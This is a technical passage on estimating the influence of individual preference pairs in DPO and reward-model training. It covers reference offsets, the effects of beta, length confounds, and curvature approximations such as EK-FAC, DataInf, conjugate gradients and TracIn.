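Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simpler version for scoring real preference pairs:

$$\beta\, e\, \Big\langle \frac{\beta}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} e_v\, u_v,\; u \Big\rangle$$

Here $V$ is the validation set and the angle brackets are a dot product. The formula has no Hessian, because they treat it as the identity matrix, which makes this a form of gradient similarity. It also has no minus sign, so a positive value marks a helpful pair, the reverse of the convention used here. (One of their appendices puts the minus sign back.)

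Each entry of $u$ is the rate at which the policy gap widens as one model weight increases. A training pair is helpful when its $u$ points the same way as the validation pairs' $u_v$, because the update that widens its own gap also widens theirs. The error weights $e$ and $e_v$ scale the two gradients as they do for a reward model. The training and validation gradients each contribute one factor of $\beta$.

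Zhang and colleagues derive a similar formula for SLiC, which replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$. The error weight is 1 when the margin is below 1 and 0 when it is above, so a pair with a margin of 1.1 has exactly zero influence. The hinge is piecewise linear, so its curvature weight is also zero. An undamped Gauss–Newton matrix for SLiC would therefore be zero and could not be inverted, whereas the identity matrix can be.

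### The reference as an offset

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gap is 15 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the policy gives the chosen response about 3.3 million times the probability of the rejected one. The pair's weights depend on the probabilities the reference policy gave the two responses.

| Reference gap | Margin | Error weight | Curvature weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
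| 15 nats | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25 nats | −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The policy and $u$ are the same in all three rows, but the pair's gradient is 2.7 times as large with a reference gap of 25 as with a gap of 5. Its influence score grows by the same factor if the rest of the data and the curvature stay the same. With a reference gap of 25, the policy still strongly favors the chosen response, but by 10 nats less than the reference does, and DPO treats that decrease as disagreement with the label.

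Under DPO, a large error weight therefore means that the policy has moved against the label relative to the reference, whereas in a reward model it means that the model ranks the two responses against the labeler. In the Everest pair, the policy still favors the rejected response, with a gap of −155 nats, but the reference gap is −170 nats, so the margin is 1.5 and the error weight is only 0.18.

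Under DPO, a pair often has a positive margin even though the policy still favors the rejected response. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on two language models of about 7 billion parameters, using some 64,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. For the model built on Mistral 7B with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin was positive on 71.8% of validation pairs, but the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability on only 49.5%. The two measures therefore disagreed in this way on at least 22% of the pairs. An auditor who looks for pairs with large error weights under DPO will miss such pairs when they are mislabeled, and may flag correctly labeled pairs on which the policy favors the chosen response less strongly than the reference policy does.

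*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weight from the gradient of the loss and describes the reference as a "data weight adjuster". The paper says the reference tends to give more weight to pairs that agree with it and less to pairs that conflict with it, which is true if the policy gap is held fixed, as in the table. In the usual setup, though, the policy starts with the same gap as the reference on every pair, so the two gaps cancel. All pairs then start with the same weight, even if the reference favors the chosen response by 40 nats on one pair and the rejected response by 40 nats on another.

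### References that differ from the starting model

The error weights are no longer uniform at the start of training if the reference is a model other than the starting one. Pan and colleagues first train a model with DPO or SimPO, a reference-free method, then use it as a "guiding reference" when they train the original model again with DPO on the same pairs. Suppose the first run widened the gap on one pair by 15 nats and narrowed it on another by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second run starts with margins of −1.5 and 0.5, which give error weights of 0.82 and 0.38. The second run therefore starts by giving more weight to the pairs the first run learned most easily.

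That is a sensible way to give noisy labels less weight, but it could make a systematic bias worse. If long preferred responses are easy to learn from, they would get extra weight in the second run because the first model had already learned to favour length. Pan and colleagues report average gains of 2.5 points on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. Those scores measure the quality of the models' answers, not which pairs the models learned from.

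Liu and colleagues tried stronger outside models as references. The Mistral-based model scored 16.25 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with itself as reference, 20.25 with a better instruction-tuned Mistral model and 15.37 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3 (11.17, against 10.46 with itself) and worst with the Mistral reference (7.85, below its score of 8.50 before DPO). Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model in training.

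Llama 3 and Tulu 2 split text into tokens differently, and Liu and colleagues found it interesting that the combination still worked. The formula makes this less surprising, because the reference model affects the policy's gradient only through one number per pair, the reference gap. Any model that can assign a probability to a whole response can supply that number.

Both models did best at $\beta = 1$ with the references that suited them, and at that setting the offset can reduce a pair's error weight to almost zero. If the reference gap is 10 nats smaller than the policy gap, the margin is 10 and the error weight is about 0.00005. If it is 10 nats larger, the weight is 0.99995. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same two offsets would give weights of 0.475 and 0.525. So changing the reference can completely reorder influence scores at one $\beta$ and barely change them at another.

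### Which checkpoint to score

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every margin is zero, every error weight is 0.5 and every curvature weight is 0.25. The Gauss–Newton score then reduces to

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\sum_v u_v^{\top} A^{-1} u, \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i u_i^{\top}$$

Neither the reference nor $\beta$ appears in the influence score at the starting checkpoint. Pairs differ only in $u$, so the score contains no information about how well the model fits a label, which would be useful for finding mislabeled pairs. One advantage of the uniform weights is that every validation pair counts.

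The opposite problem appears at the end of training. Suppose a few hundred pairs with long winners taught the model to write at length during the first epoch, and their margins have since grown to 5. Their error weights are now 0.007, so their scores are close to zero. These scores correctly reflect that slightly upweighting the pairs now would have little effect, but they leave out the pairs' effect earlier in training.

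Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 comparisons for five epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, and scored every training pair against 3,000 validation pairs after each epoch. Early in training, pairs with larger margins tended to have more helpful scores, with a correlation of 0.67 for the Llama model. By the fifth epoch the correlation had fallen to 0.06. A likely reason is that the error weight pulls the scores of well-learned pairs toward zero just as their margins become the largest, though Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

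Checkpoint selection matters in ordinary DPO training too. Liu and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, whereas the recipe they started from keeps the last one, even though it has usually overfitted. An overfitted policy has small error weights on most of its training pairs, so the few it still gets wrong will dominate the ranking. Adding up scores from several checkpoints would be safer, but it takes much more compute. Scoring one checkpoint of the Llama model took Zhang and colleagues about ten hours on a single high-end GPU, even without a Hessian.

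### What $\beta$ does to a score

With the weights written out, the Gauss–Newton matrix under DPO is $\beta^2$ times the average of $c_i u_i u_i^\top$. Its inverse contains $1/\beta^2$, which cancels the $\beta^2$ in the influence formula:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,e \sum_v e_v\, u_v^{\top} \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\, u_i u_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1} u$$

So undamped scores depend on $\beta$ only through the margins, but the effect can still be large. If the policy has gained 10 nats on one pair and lost 10 on another, their error weights are 0.27 and 0.73 at $\beta = 0.1$, but 0.475 and 0.525 at $\beta = 0.01$. In practice a smaller $\beta$ also lets the policy move further from the reference, which spreads the margins out again.

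Damping breaks the cancellation, because the added constant doesn't shrink with $\beta^2$. In a direction where the average of $c_i (u_i^\top v)^2$ is 20, the curvature at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.2, and damping of 0.01 raises it by 5%. At $\beta = 0.01$ the curvature is 0.002, and the same damping multiplies it by six. Reusing a damping value from a run with a different $\beta$ may therefore give something close to gradient similarity. Setting the damping as a fraction of the average curvature avoids this.

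Gradient similarity doesn't use an inverse Hessian, so the factor $\beta^2$ doesn't cancel. Within one model, this factor multiplies every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But for equal gradients and error weights, scores at $\beta = 0.1$ are 100 times as large as scores at $\beta = 0.01$, so a fixed cutoff for flagging pairs can't be reused across models with different $\beta$.

There is also a cost to leaving out the second term of the pairwise Hessian, the one that the Gauss–Newton matrix drops. Under DPO that term has a factor of $\beta$ and the term that remains has $\beta^2$, so the ratio of their weights is $1/(\beta\,\sigma(m))$. At the starting checkpoint with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 20, against 2 for a reward model with a margin of zero. The margin's curvature matters here too, as it does for a reward model, but a small $\beta$ makes it harder to defend the Gauss–Newton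 matrix as an approximation to the Hessian. (For the modified question that Bae and colleagues identified, it remains exact.)

The best values of $\beta$ can be much smaller than the customary 0.1. For Liu and colleagues' Mistral-based model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.03 at 0.1 to 16.25 at 0.01 and fell to 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu 2 peaked at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Influence scores from a run at 0.1 may thus apply to a rather different model from the one a developer would want to deploy.

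### When the same pairs trained the reference

So far the influence formula has assumed a fixed reference and measured only how the policy responds to a pair. That is reasonable in the setup of Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tune each model on ordinary dialogues before introducing the preference pairs. But with a guiding reference of the kind Pan and colleagues use, each pair affects both the policy and the reference. The same happens if developers replace the reference with the latest policy between rounds of training. Liu and colleagues report that Gorbatovski and colleagues found such updates improve DPO.

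To include this second path, let $\varphi$ stand for the reference's weights, and let $a_i = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$ and $b_i = \beta\,\nabla_\varphi \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the margin gradients of the policy and the reference for pair $i$. The pair's training gradient is $-e_i a_i$. The reference's weights affect only $e_i$ in that expression. Raising the reference gap lowers the margin, which raises the error weight at the rate $c_i$, so

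$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \varphi}\big(-e_i\, a_i\big) = -\,c_i\, a_i\, b_i^{\top}$$

This cross term is minus the curvature weight times the outer product of the two margin gradients. Now give one pair $z$ slightly more weight, as in the original derivation, and let the reference shift by $\delta\varphi$ as a result. For the policy to be at a minimum again, its own shift must satisfy

$$H\,\delta\theta - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}\Big)\,\delta\varphi + \nabla \ell(z) = 0$$

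and therefore

$$\delta\theta = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z) + H^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}\Big)\,\delta\varphi$$

The first part is the usual influence estimate. The second is omitted when the reference is treated as frozen. The reference's shift $\delta\varphi$ is itself an influence estimate, computed with the loss and Hessian from the reference's training.

If the policy and the reference have the same margin gradients, the sum in the second part becomes the Gauss–Newton matrix, which cancels against its inverse and leaves $\delta\varphi$. The policy then moves by the same amount as the reference, in addition to its own response to the pair. This holds exactly for a policy whose log-probability gaps are linear in its weights, because the DPO loss then depends only on the difference between the two sets of weights.

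A small example shows the size of the omission. Suppose the longer response won seven of ten comparisons, each between a longer and a shorter response. The policy can learn only how many nats to add in favor of the longer response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives a 70% probability to a long winner, which takes 8.47 nats. If the result becomes the reference for a second round on the same pairs, the policy adds another 8.47 nats and ends up 16.9 nats above the original checkpoint.

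Deleting one pair with a long winner leaves six long winners among nine pairs. Each round now adds 6.9 nats, for a total of 13.9, so the deletion removes 3.1 nats of length preference. The ordinary influence formula, applied at the end of the second round with the reference frozen, predicts a drop of 1.4 nats. Most of the gap arises because the formula omits the deletion's effect on the first round, which carries into the second through the reference. A little comes from using a linear estimate for the effect of removing one pair in ten.

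The choice of validation loss can also hide influence that passes through the reference. For a validation pair in which the shorter response won, deleting the training pair lowers the loss from 1.20 to 1.10 if the loss uses the updated reference. This is the same change as after a single round, because the margin then measures only what the policy learned since the update. If the loss uses the original checkpoint as the reference, it falls from 1.86 to 1.61. To find out what made the final model long-winded, it is therefore better to measure its behavior against the original checkpoint, or by the policy gap alone.

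In this linear case, a second round is also equivalent to halving $\beta$, since a single round at $\beta = 0.05$ would add the same 16.9 nats. This could explain part of the benefit of a guiding reference. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues searched for the best $\beta$ for each method and trained for one epoch, far from the converged solution assumed here.

In other methods, influence can take a similar path through the pair weights. *Weighted preference optimization*, described in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a factor that depends on the current policy and is larger for pairs more compatible with it. Each training step treats this factor as a constant. But a pair that changes the policy also changes the factors on all the other pairs, and an influence formula that treats the factors as constants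 leaves out this effect.

### Long responses and the sum over tokens

A language model's log-probability for a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments it produces one at a time:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so a 900-token response contributes nine times as many terms as a 100-token one. If the policy itself wrote the responses, the token gradients average to zero and are uncorrelated, so the typical norm of the sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens and is three times as large for the longer response. If the terms share a direction, as they might when another model wrote the text in a style the policy rarely uses, the factor can approach nine. A reward model outputs one score for the whole response, so its loss has no built-in sum over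 tokens.

This complicates a search for length bias. When the two responses in a pair differ greatly in length, $u$ consists mostly of the long one's gradient, whichever response won. Pairs with long responses will then tend to rank among both the most harmful and the most helpful. If the validation set consists of short winners over long losers, its gradients also come mainly from the long responses. A training pair whose long winner deserved to win may therefore get a high score because its gradient is large.

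That score may be right, because each token before the end of a response is also a point at which the model didn't stop, and training on a long winner makes stopping slightly less likely at each of them. Liu and colleagues found that, among tokens that appeared often enough to measure, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token most. Both this effect and the length of the outputs grew as $\beta$ shrank. A long winner can therefore do more than a short one to make a policy verbose. That doesn't mean the labeler who chose it was biased, and a list of high-scoring pairs isn't enough to distinguish the effect of length from labeler bias.

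The pairs' labels don't account for all of the added length. With $\beta = 0.01$, the Mistral-based model wrote responses 75% longer on average than before DPO. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the loss and trained on the same comparisons, the best-performing version wrote 3.6 times as much as the original model. Removing a set of flagged pairs might shorten such a model's outputs, but so might a different reference or a larger $\beta$.

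Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how gradient size varies with response length, so it is hard to judge from their results how strong the confound is in real DPO runs. An argument from Zhang and colleagues makes it more worrying. They suppose that a fraction $\eta$ of validation labels is wrong and that the resulting error in the validation gradient is random and equally large in every direction. The variance of a pair's score error is then $\eta^2 \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient error and $g$ is the training pair's gradient, so the typical error is proportional to the gradient's norm. If long responses have larger gradients, their scores are the noisiest, and this noise can also push them to the top of the list.

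Inverting the Hessian only partly helps. It shrinks directions in which long responses have produced a lot of curvature, but if two pairs differ only in the norm of $u$, it leaves the ratio of their scores unchanged. Dividing each $u$ by its norm removes the difference in size, but the resulting score measures whether a pair pulls in the same direction as the validation set and no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

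SimPO builds a normalization into training. Its margin, as Pan and colleagues give it, is

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a fixed target. Each response's gradient becomes an average over tokens, and the constant $\gamma$ takes the place of the reference gap, so the offset is the same for every pair. But this is a different loss, and it trains a different model. Using its gradients to explain a policy trained with DPO would estimate the influence of pairs on a run that never took place. For a model that already exists, it is safer to keep the DPO gradients and compare each flagged pair with others whose responses have similar lengths. If long winners that a careful reader judges correct score as high as long winners that the reader judges wrong,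 the ranking has mostly found length.

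## Approximating the curvature: EK-FAC, DataInf, conjugate gradients and gradient similarity

Nobody has to invert the full curvature matrix to get influence scores. The formula needs only the damped inverse times the validation gradient, which is a single vector with one entry per trained weight:

$$q = (C + \lambda I)^{-1} g_{\text{val}}, \qquad \mathcal{I}(z) = -\,q^{\top}\nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, $\lambda$ is the damping and $C$ is the curvature matrix, which may be the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher. Once $q$ is computed, scoring a pair takes one gradient and one dot product. Roger Grosse and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, list computing $q$ before scoring as one of the main computational advantages over retraining. EK-FAC, DataInf and conjugate gradients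 approximate $q$, while gradient similarity uses $g_{\text{val}}$ in its place.

A preference set has thousands or hundreds of thousands of pairs, so computing a gradient for every pair is feasible and the main difficulty is the curvature. Grosse and colleagues worked with pretraining text, where computing the gradient of every sequence would take as much compute as pretraining the model again.

### EK-FAC for an ordinary layer

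Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) relies on the structure of a neural network's gradients. In a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the weights form a $P \times M$ matrix, and their gradient for a single token is $b\,a^{\top}$, where $a$ lists the layer's inputs and $b$ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. With $M = P = 4{,}096$, the layer has 16.8 million weights, and its curvature matrix would have 281 trillion entries.

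The older method, K-FAC, makes two assumptions. It treats the gradients of different layers as uncorrelated, so each layer gets its own matrix. It also treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, which splits the layer's matrix into two small factors:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[b b^{\top}]$$

The Kronecker product $A \otimes S$ is a large matrix that holds every entry of $A$ multiplied by every entry of $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so we can multiply a gradient $V$ by the inverse without writing out the large matrix. We compute $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$ instead, where $S^{-1}$ and $A^{-1}$ are each 4,096 by 4,096.

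EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along them. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, collected as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, combine into $M \times P$ directions in the layer's weights. K-FAC sets the curvature along each direction to the product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead uses the average squared size of the data's gradients along that direction, which gives a table $\Lambda$ with one entry per weight. To apply the damped inverse, EK-FAC rotates the gradient $V$ into these directions ($Q_S^{\top} V Q_A$), divides each entry by the matching entry of $\Lambda$ plus $\lambda$, and rotates the result back.

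Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of the average entry of $\Lambda$. Under DPO, this also keeps the damping in proportion to $\Lambda$ when $\beta$ changes. They fitted the factors once per model, for models of up to 52 billion weights, after which each additional validation gradient needed only matrix multiplications. They computed influence for the multilayer-perceptron layers and held the attention weights fixed.

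### EK-FAC for preference pairs

No published study appears to have used EK-FAC on a reward-model or DPO loss. Grosse and colleagues analyzed pretrained models and listed fine-tuning on human preferences as future work. The procedure below is therefore derived from their algorithm.

1. Run the model on both responses and compute the margin $m$.
2. Backpropagate each response's score (or, under DPO, $\beta$ times its log-probability) and record $a_t$ and $b_t$ for every token $t$ at every layer.
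3. Draw a label at random. The recorded winner wins with probability $\sigma(m)$ and the other response wins with probability $1-\sigma(m)$. The slope of the loss for the drawn label scales the $b_t$.
4. Average $a_t a_t^{\top}$ and $b_t b_t^{\top}$ over tokens and pairs to get $A$ and $S$, and compute their eigenvectors.
5. Pass over the data again. For each pair, add up the gradient over all tokens of both responses, with a minus sign for the rejected one, and use the squared sizes of this whole-pair gradient to fill $\Lambda$.
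6. Apply the damped inverse to the validation gradient.

Drawing the label at random in step 3 produces Gauss–Newton weights, whereas using the recorded label would produce the empirical Fisher. With pairs, the random draw is avoidable because a comparison has only two possible outcomes, while a next-token prediction has tens of thousands. The gradients for the two outcomes differ only in the number that multiplies the margin gradient, and the square of that number averages to the curvature weight $c$. Scaling the margin gradient by $\sqrt{c}$ therefore gives the exact average with no sampling noise.

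EK-FAC code for language models can't be used unchanged for DPO, because it draws each next token from the model's own predictions. Running it on the responses in a DPO dataset would give the curvature of the next-token prediction loss instead of the DPO loss. For DPO, the text stays fixed and the only random outcome is which response wins. The log-probabilities must also be summed over tokens. Grosse and colleagues require sums for next-token prediction too, because averaging breaks the match between the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices.

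Step 5 matters more for pairs than for ordinary text because $A$ and $S$ are computed as if tokens were independent. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and every token raises its own response's score by 1 along some direction in the weights. The chosen response contributes 100 and the rejected one −100, so the pair's gradient along this direction is zero, but treating the 200 tokens as independent gives a squared gradient of 200. Along a direction where each token in the chosen response raises its score by 1 and each token in the rejected response lowers its score by 1, the pair's gradient is 200 and its square is 40,000, but the independence assumption again gives 200.

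Refitting on whole-pair gradients recovers both values, 0 and 40,000, while refitting on each response separately would give 20,000 in both cases. Anyone adapting existing code therefore has to subtract the two responses' gradients before squaring them.

Some error remains after the refit because the directions still come from the token-level factors and EK-FAC keeps only one curvature value per direction. If a habit such as preferring long, wrong answers spans several directions, the matrix leaves out the terms that connect them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for correlations between tokens in ordinary text.

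LoRA reduces the number of trained weights far more than it reduces the memory EK-FAC needs for the curvature. EK-FAC stores $M^2 + P^2 + MP$ numbers per layer, which is 50 million for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer. Rank-16 LoRA replaces that layer's 16.8 million trainable weights with 131,072, a reduction by a factor of 128. These weights are split between a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16 outputs and another with 16 inputs and 4,096 outputs. EK-FAC still needs a 4,096-by-4,096 factor for each matrix, so storage falls by only a third, to 34 million numbers.

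Grosse and colleagues checked the accuracy of the scores against a direct solution of the modified problem that Bae and colleagues identified, in which the model stays close to its present outputs and weights. On small networks and a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC did about as well as a slower iterative solver, and both did better than plain dot products of gradients. The language-model test used next-token prediction, so it doesn't show how well the factored matrix fits the curvature of a loss on preference pairs.

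### DataInf

Kwon and colleagues proposed DataInf for models fine-tuned with LoRA. It begins with the empirical Fisher, $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}$, where $g_i$ is the loss gradient of training pair $i$. The difficulty is that the inverse applies to the whole sum. DataInf moves it inside:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

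Each matrix on the right is a multiple of the identity plus one outer product, and the Sherman–Morrison formula inverts such a matrix exactly:

$$\big(g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^{\top}}{\lambda + g_i^{\top} g_i}\Big)$$

Min and colleagues use this closed form with the Bradley–Terry gradients of their reward models. Multiplying it by the validation gradient gives

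$$q \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(g_{\text{val}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{g_i^{\top} g_{\text{val}}}{\lambda + g_i^{\top} g_i}\; g_i\Big)$$

So $q$ is the validation gradient with a correction for each training pair, and the formula uses only dot products and vector sums. Li and colleagues adapt the formula to each stage of preference training by using the next-token loss for supervised fine-tuning, the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model and the DPO loss for DPO.

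The inverse of an average is not the average of the inverses, and it's possible to write down the error. Let $B_i = g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I$, with average $\bar B$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i B_i^{-1} - \bar B^{-1} = \bar B^{-1}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (B_i - \bar B)\,B_i^{-1}(B_i - \bar B)\Big]\bar B^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is never negative in any direction, so DataInf never underestimates the inverse curvature. If no gradient is longer than $R$, the error is at most $R^4/\lambda^3$. A gradient with $d$ entries, each no larger than $\kappa$ in magnitude, has a squared length of at most $d\kappa^2$, so the bound becomes $d^2\kappa^4/\lambda^3$, which grows with the square of the number of weights.

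The argument for using DataInf with LoRA is that DataInf's error bound grows with $d^2$, and $d$ is much smaller for LoRA. If the calculation runs one weight matrix at a time, $d$ is 16.8 million for the full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and 65,536 for each of its rank-16 LoRA matrices. With equal damping and gradient entries of equal size, the bound is about 65,000 times smaller for LoRA.

A smaller bound isn't necessarily useful, however. Neither matrix can have an eigenvalue above $1/\lambda$, so the error can never exceed $1/\lambda$ anyway. The bound improves on that limit only when $\lambda > R^2$, and with that much damping the curvature changes $q$ by less than a factor of two in any direction. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy only where the scores would already be close to gradient similarity.

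To see what the swap does with less damping, suppose every gradient has length 1, the damping is 0.01, and each pair's gradient either points along a given direction or is perpendicular to it.

| Share of pairs along the direction | Exact damped inverse | DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 50.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 |

With the exact inverse, the direction that half the pairs constrain has 25 times the curvature of the one that 1% of them constrain. With DataInf, it has only twice the curvature. Real gradients are neither parallel nor perpendicular, but DataInf will still tend to shrink differences in curvature unless nearly all pairs constrain the same direction.

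Two changes to DataInf would take little computation, and neither appears in the preference studies that use it. The first is to replace the weights in the matrix. The gradients $g_i$ contain the error weight, so the matrix has empirical Fisher weights, with the side effects for mislabeled pairs described earlier. Multiplying each $g_i$ in the correction sum by $e^{m_i/2}$, where $m_i$ is the pair's margin, gives the matrix Gauss–Newton weights instead. This requires one stored number per pair and no further backpropagation.

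The other change removes the swap altogether. Each pair adds a single outer product, so the curvature of $n$ pairs has rank at most $n$, and the Woodbury identity gives the exact damped inverse from a table $K$ of dot products between the pairs' gradients:

$$q = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(g_{\text{val}} - \sum_i w_i\, g_i\Big), \qquad w = (K + n\lambda I)^{-1} k, \qquad k_i = g_i^{\top} g_{\text{val}}$$

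DataInf amounts to deleting the off-diagonal entries of $K$, which measure how much two pairs overlap, and multiplying the diagonal by $n$. Storing $K$ would take 0.9 GB for the 15,000 pairs of Min and colleagues, but 573 GB for the 378,341 pairs in the DPO dataset for the open language model OLMo 2. At that size, an approximation becomes attractive again.

### Compressing the gradients

The obstacle for all of these methods is storing the gradients. Min and colleagues report that one LoRA gradient from their reward model has 42 million entries and takes up 160 MB, so the gradients for 15,000 pairs take up 2.4 TB. If the gradients aren't stored, DataInf has to compute each one at least twice, once to build $q$ and once to score the pairs.

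They compress each gradient with OPORP ("one permutation, one random projection"), which randomly shuffles the entries, multiplies each by a random number with mean zero (for instance +1 or −1), then divides the list into equal bins and sums the entries in each. With about 65,000 bins, each bin sums some 640 entries and the compressed gradient takes 256 KB, so all 15,000 fit in 3.8 GB. Every gradient must use the same shuffle and random numbers.

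The random signs preserve the dot products. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, each bin contributes the products of matching entries, which are the terms of the true dot product, and products of entries that don't match. The mismatched products have random signs, so they cancel on average. They leave noise with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{65{,}000}$, or 0.4%, of the product of the two gradients' lengths.

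That error is small for a pair whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the validation gradient, but at a similarity of 0.001 the score is mostly noise. Compression should therefore preserve the top and bottom of a ranking and scramble the middle, which is tolerable for an auditor who reads only the top.

Min and colleagues report a 2.5-times speedup over DataInf without compression, since their version needs a single pass of backpropagation and then computes the scores in seconds. The stored gradients also don't depend on the validation set, so an auditor who has searched a reward model for length bias and now wants to look for sycophancy only has to compute the gradients of the new validation pairs.

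### Conjugate gradients

The vector $q$ is also the solution of the linear system $(C + \lambda I)\,q = g_{\text{val}}$, and an iterative solver can find it without ever forming $C$. It needs only the product of $C$ with a given vector. For the Hessian, two rounds of backpropagation supply this. For the Gauss–Newton matrix of a set of pairs, the product with a vector $p$ is

$$G p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\, (\nabla m_i^{\top} p)\, \nabla m_i$$

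One forward-mode pass computes $\nabla m_i^{\top} p$, the rate at which each margin changes along $p$. One backward pass then computes the sum, with each margin weighted by $c_i$ times its rate.

The conjugate gradient method starts with $q = 0$ and tracks the residual, $g_{\text{val}} - (C + \lambda I)q$. At each step it multiplies the search direction by $C + \lambda I$, moves $q$ along that direction by the best distance, and updates the residual. It then chooses a new direction that won't undo the progress along earlier ones.

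The two-weight model from the introduction illustrates this. Its curvatures are 10 and 0.1, the validation gradient is $(1, -1)$ and the training gradient is $(1, 1)$. After one conjugate gradient step without damping, $q$ is $(0.2, -0.2)$. This is still a multiple of the validation gradient, so the training pair scores zero, as it does under gradient similarity. After two steps $q$ is $(0.1, -10)$, the exact solution, and the score is 9.9. Stopping early gives a score between gradient similarity and true influence, and the low-curvature directions, where a single pair can have the most effect, tend to be solved last.

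The number of steps depends on the ratio of the largest damped curvature to the smallest. If the largest curvature is 100 and the damping is 0.01, the standard bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error after about 380 steps. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient over all the pairs, so the whole solve would take more compute than 90 training runs of four epochs. Convergence is often faster than this, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a good solution for a single query can take thousands of iterations.

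Fein and Aranguiz-Dias made this practical for their small reward model by estimating each Hessian product from a fresh random batch of 20 training pairs. But the step sizes are correct only if the matrix stays the same, and here it changes at every step. The residual then no longer measures how far $q$ is from solving any one system, although the algorithm uses it to decide when to stop. For this reason, Grosse and colleagues call conjugate gradients inherently a full-batch method.

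The usual alternative for small batches is LiSSA, the slower solver in their comparison. It repeats a simpler update,

$$q_{j} = g_{\text{val}} + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde C + \lambda I)\big)\, q_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde C$ is the curvature of a small batch and $\alpha$ is a step size small enough for the process to settle. Multiplying the final $q_j$ by $\alpha$ gives the estimate. LiSSA tolerates batches because it doesn't rely on relations between successive directions, but it too can take thousands of steps.

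Negative curvature is a problem for both. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the loss landscapes of neural networks are often singular or negatively curved. If a search direction has negative curvature that the damping doesn't offset, conjugate gradients takes a step in the wrong direction. Using the Gauss–Newton product avoids this.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran a separate solve for each of 100 validation pairs and then ranked the training pairs by their average score. They could have reduced the computation further by solving once for the average of the 100 validation gradients. The exact solution is linear in the validation gradient, so this would give the same ranking. Separate solves are worth the extra computation only if someone wants to know which validation pairs a training pair affects.

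### Gradient similarity and TracIn

Replacing $C + \lambda I$ with the identity matrix leaves the dot product of the two gradients. This dot product can also be justified without assuming that training has reached a minimum, because one step of gradient descent on pair $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the validation loss by approximately $-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^{\top} \nabla \ell(z)$.

TracIn applies this idea along the training run. It adds up the dot products at several saved checkpoints $\theta_k$, each multiplied by the learning rate $\eta_k$ in force at the time:

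$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(z) = -\sum_k \eta_k\, g_{\text{val}}(\theta_k)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_k)$$

TracIn therefore still credits preference pairs that the model learned early, whose last-checkpoint scores have shrunk along with their error weights. It ignores how an early update affected later ones, so the update's effect still counts in full even if later training erased it.

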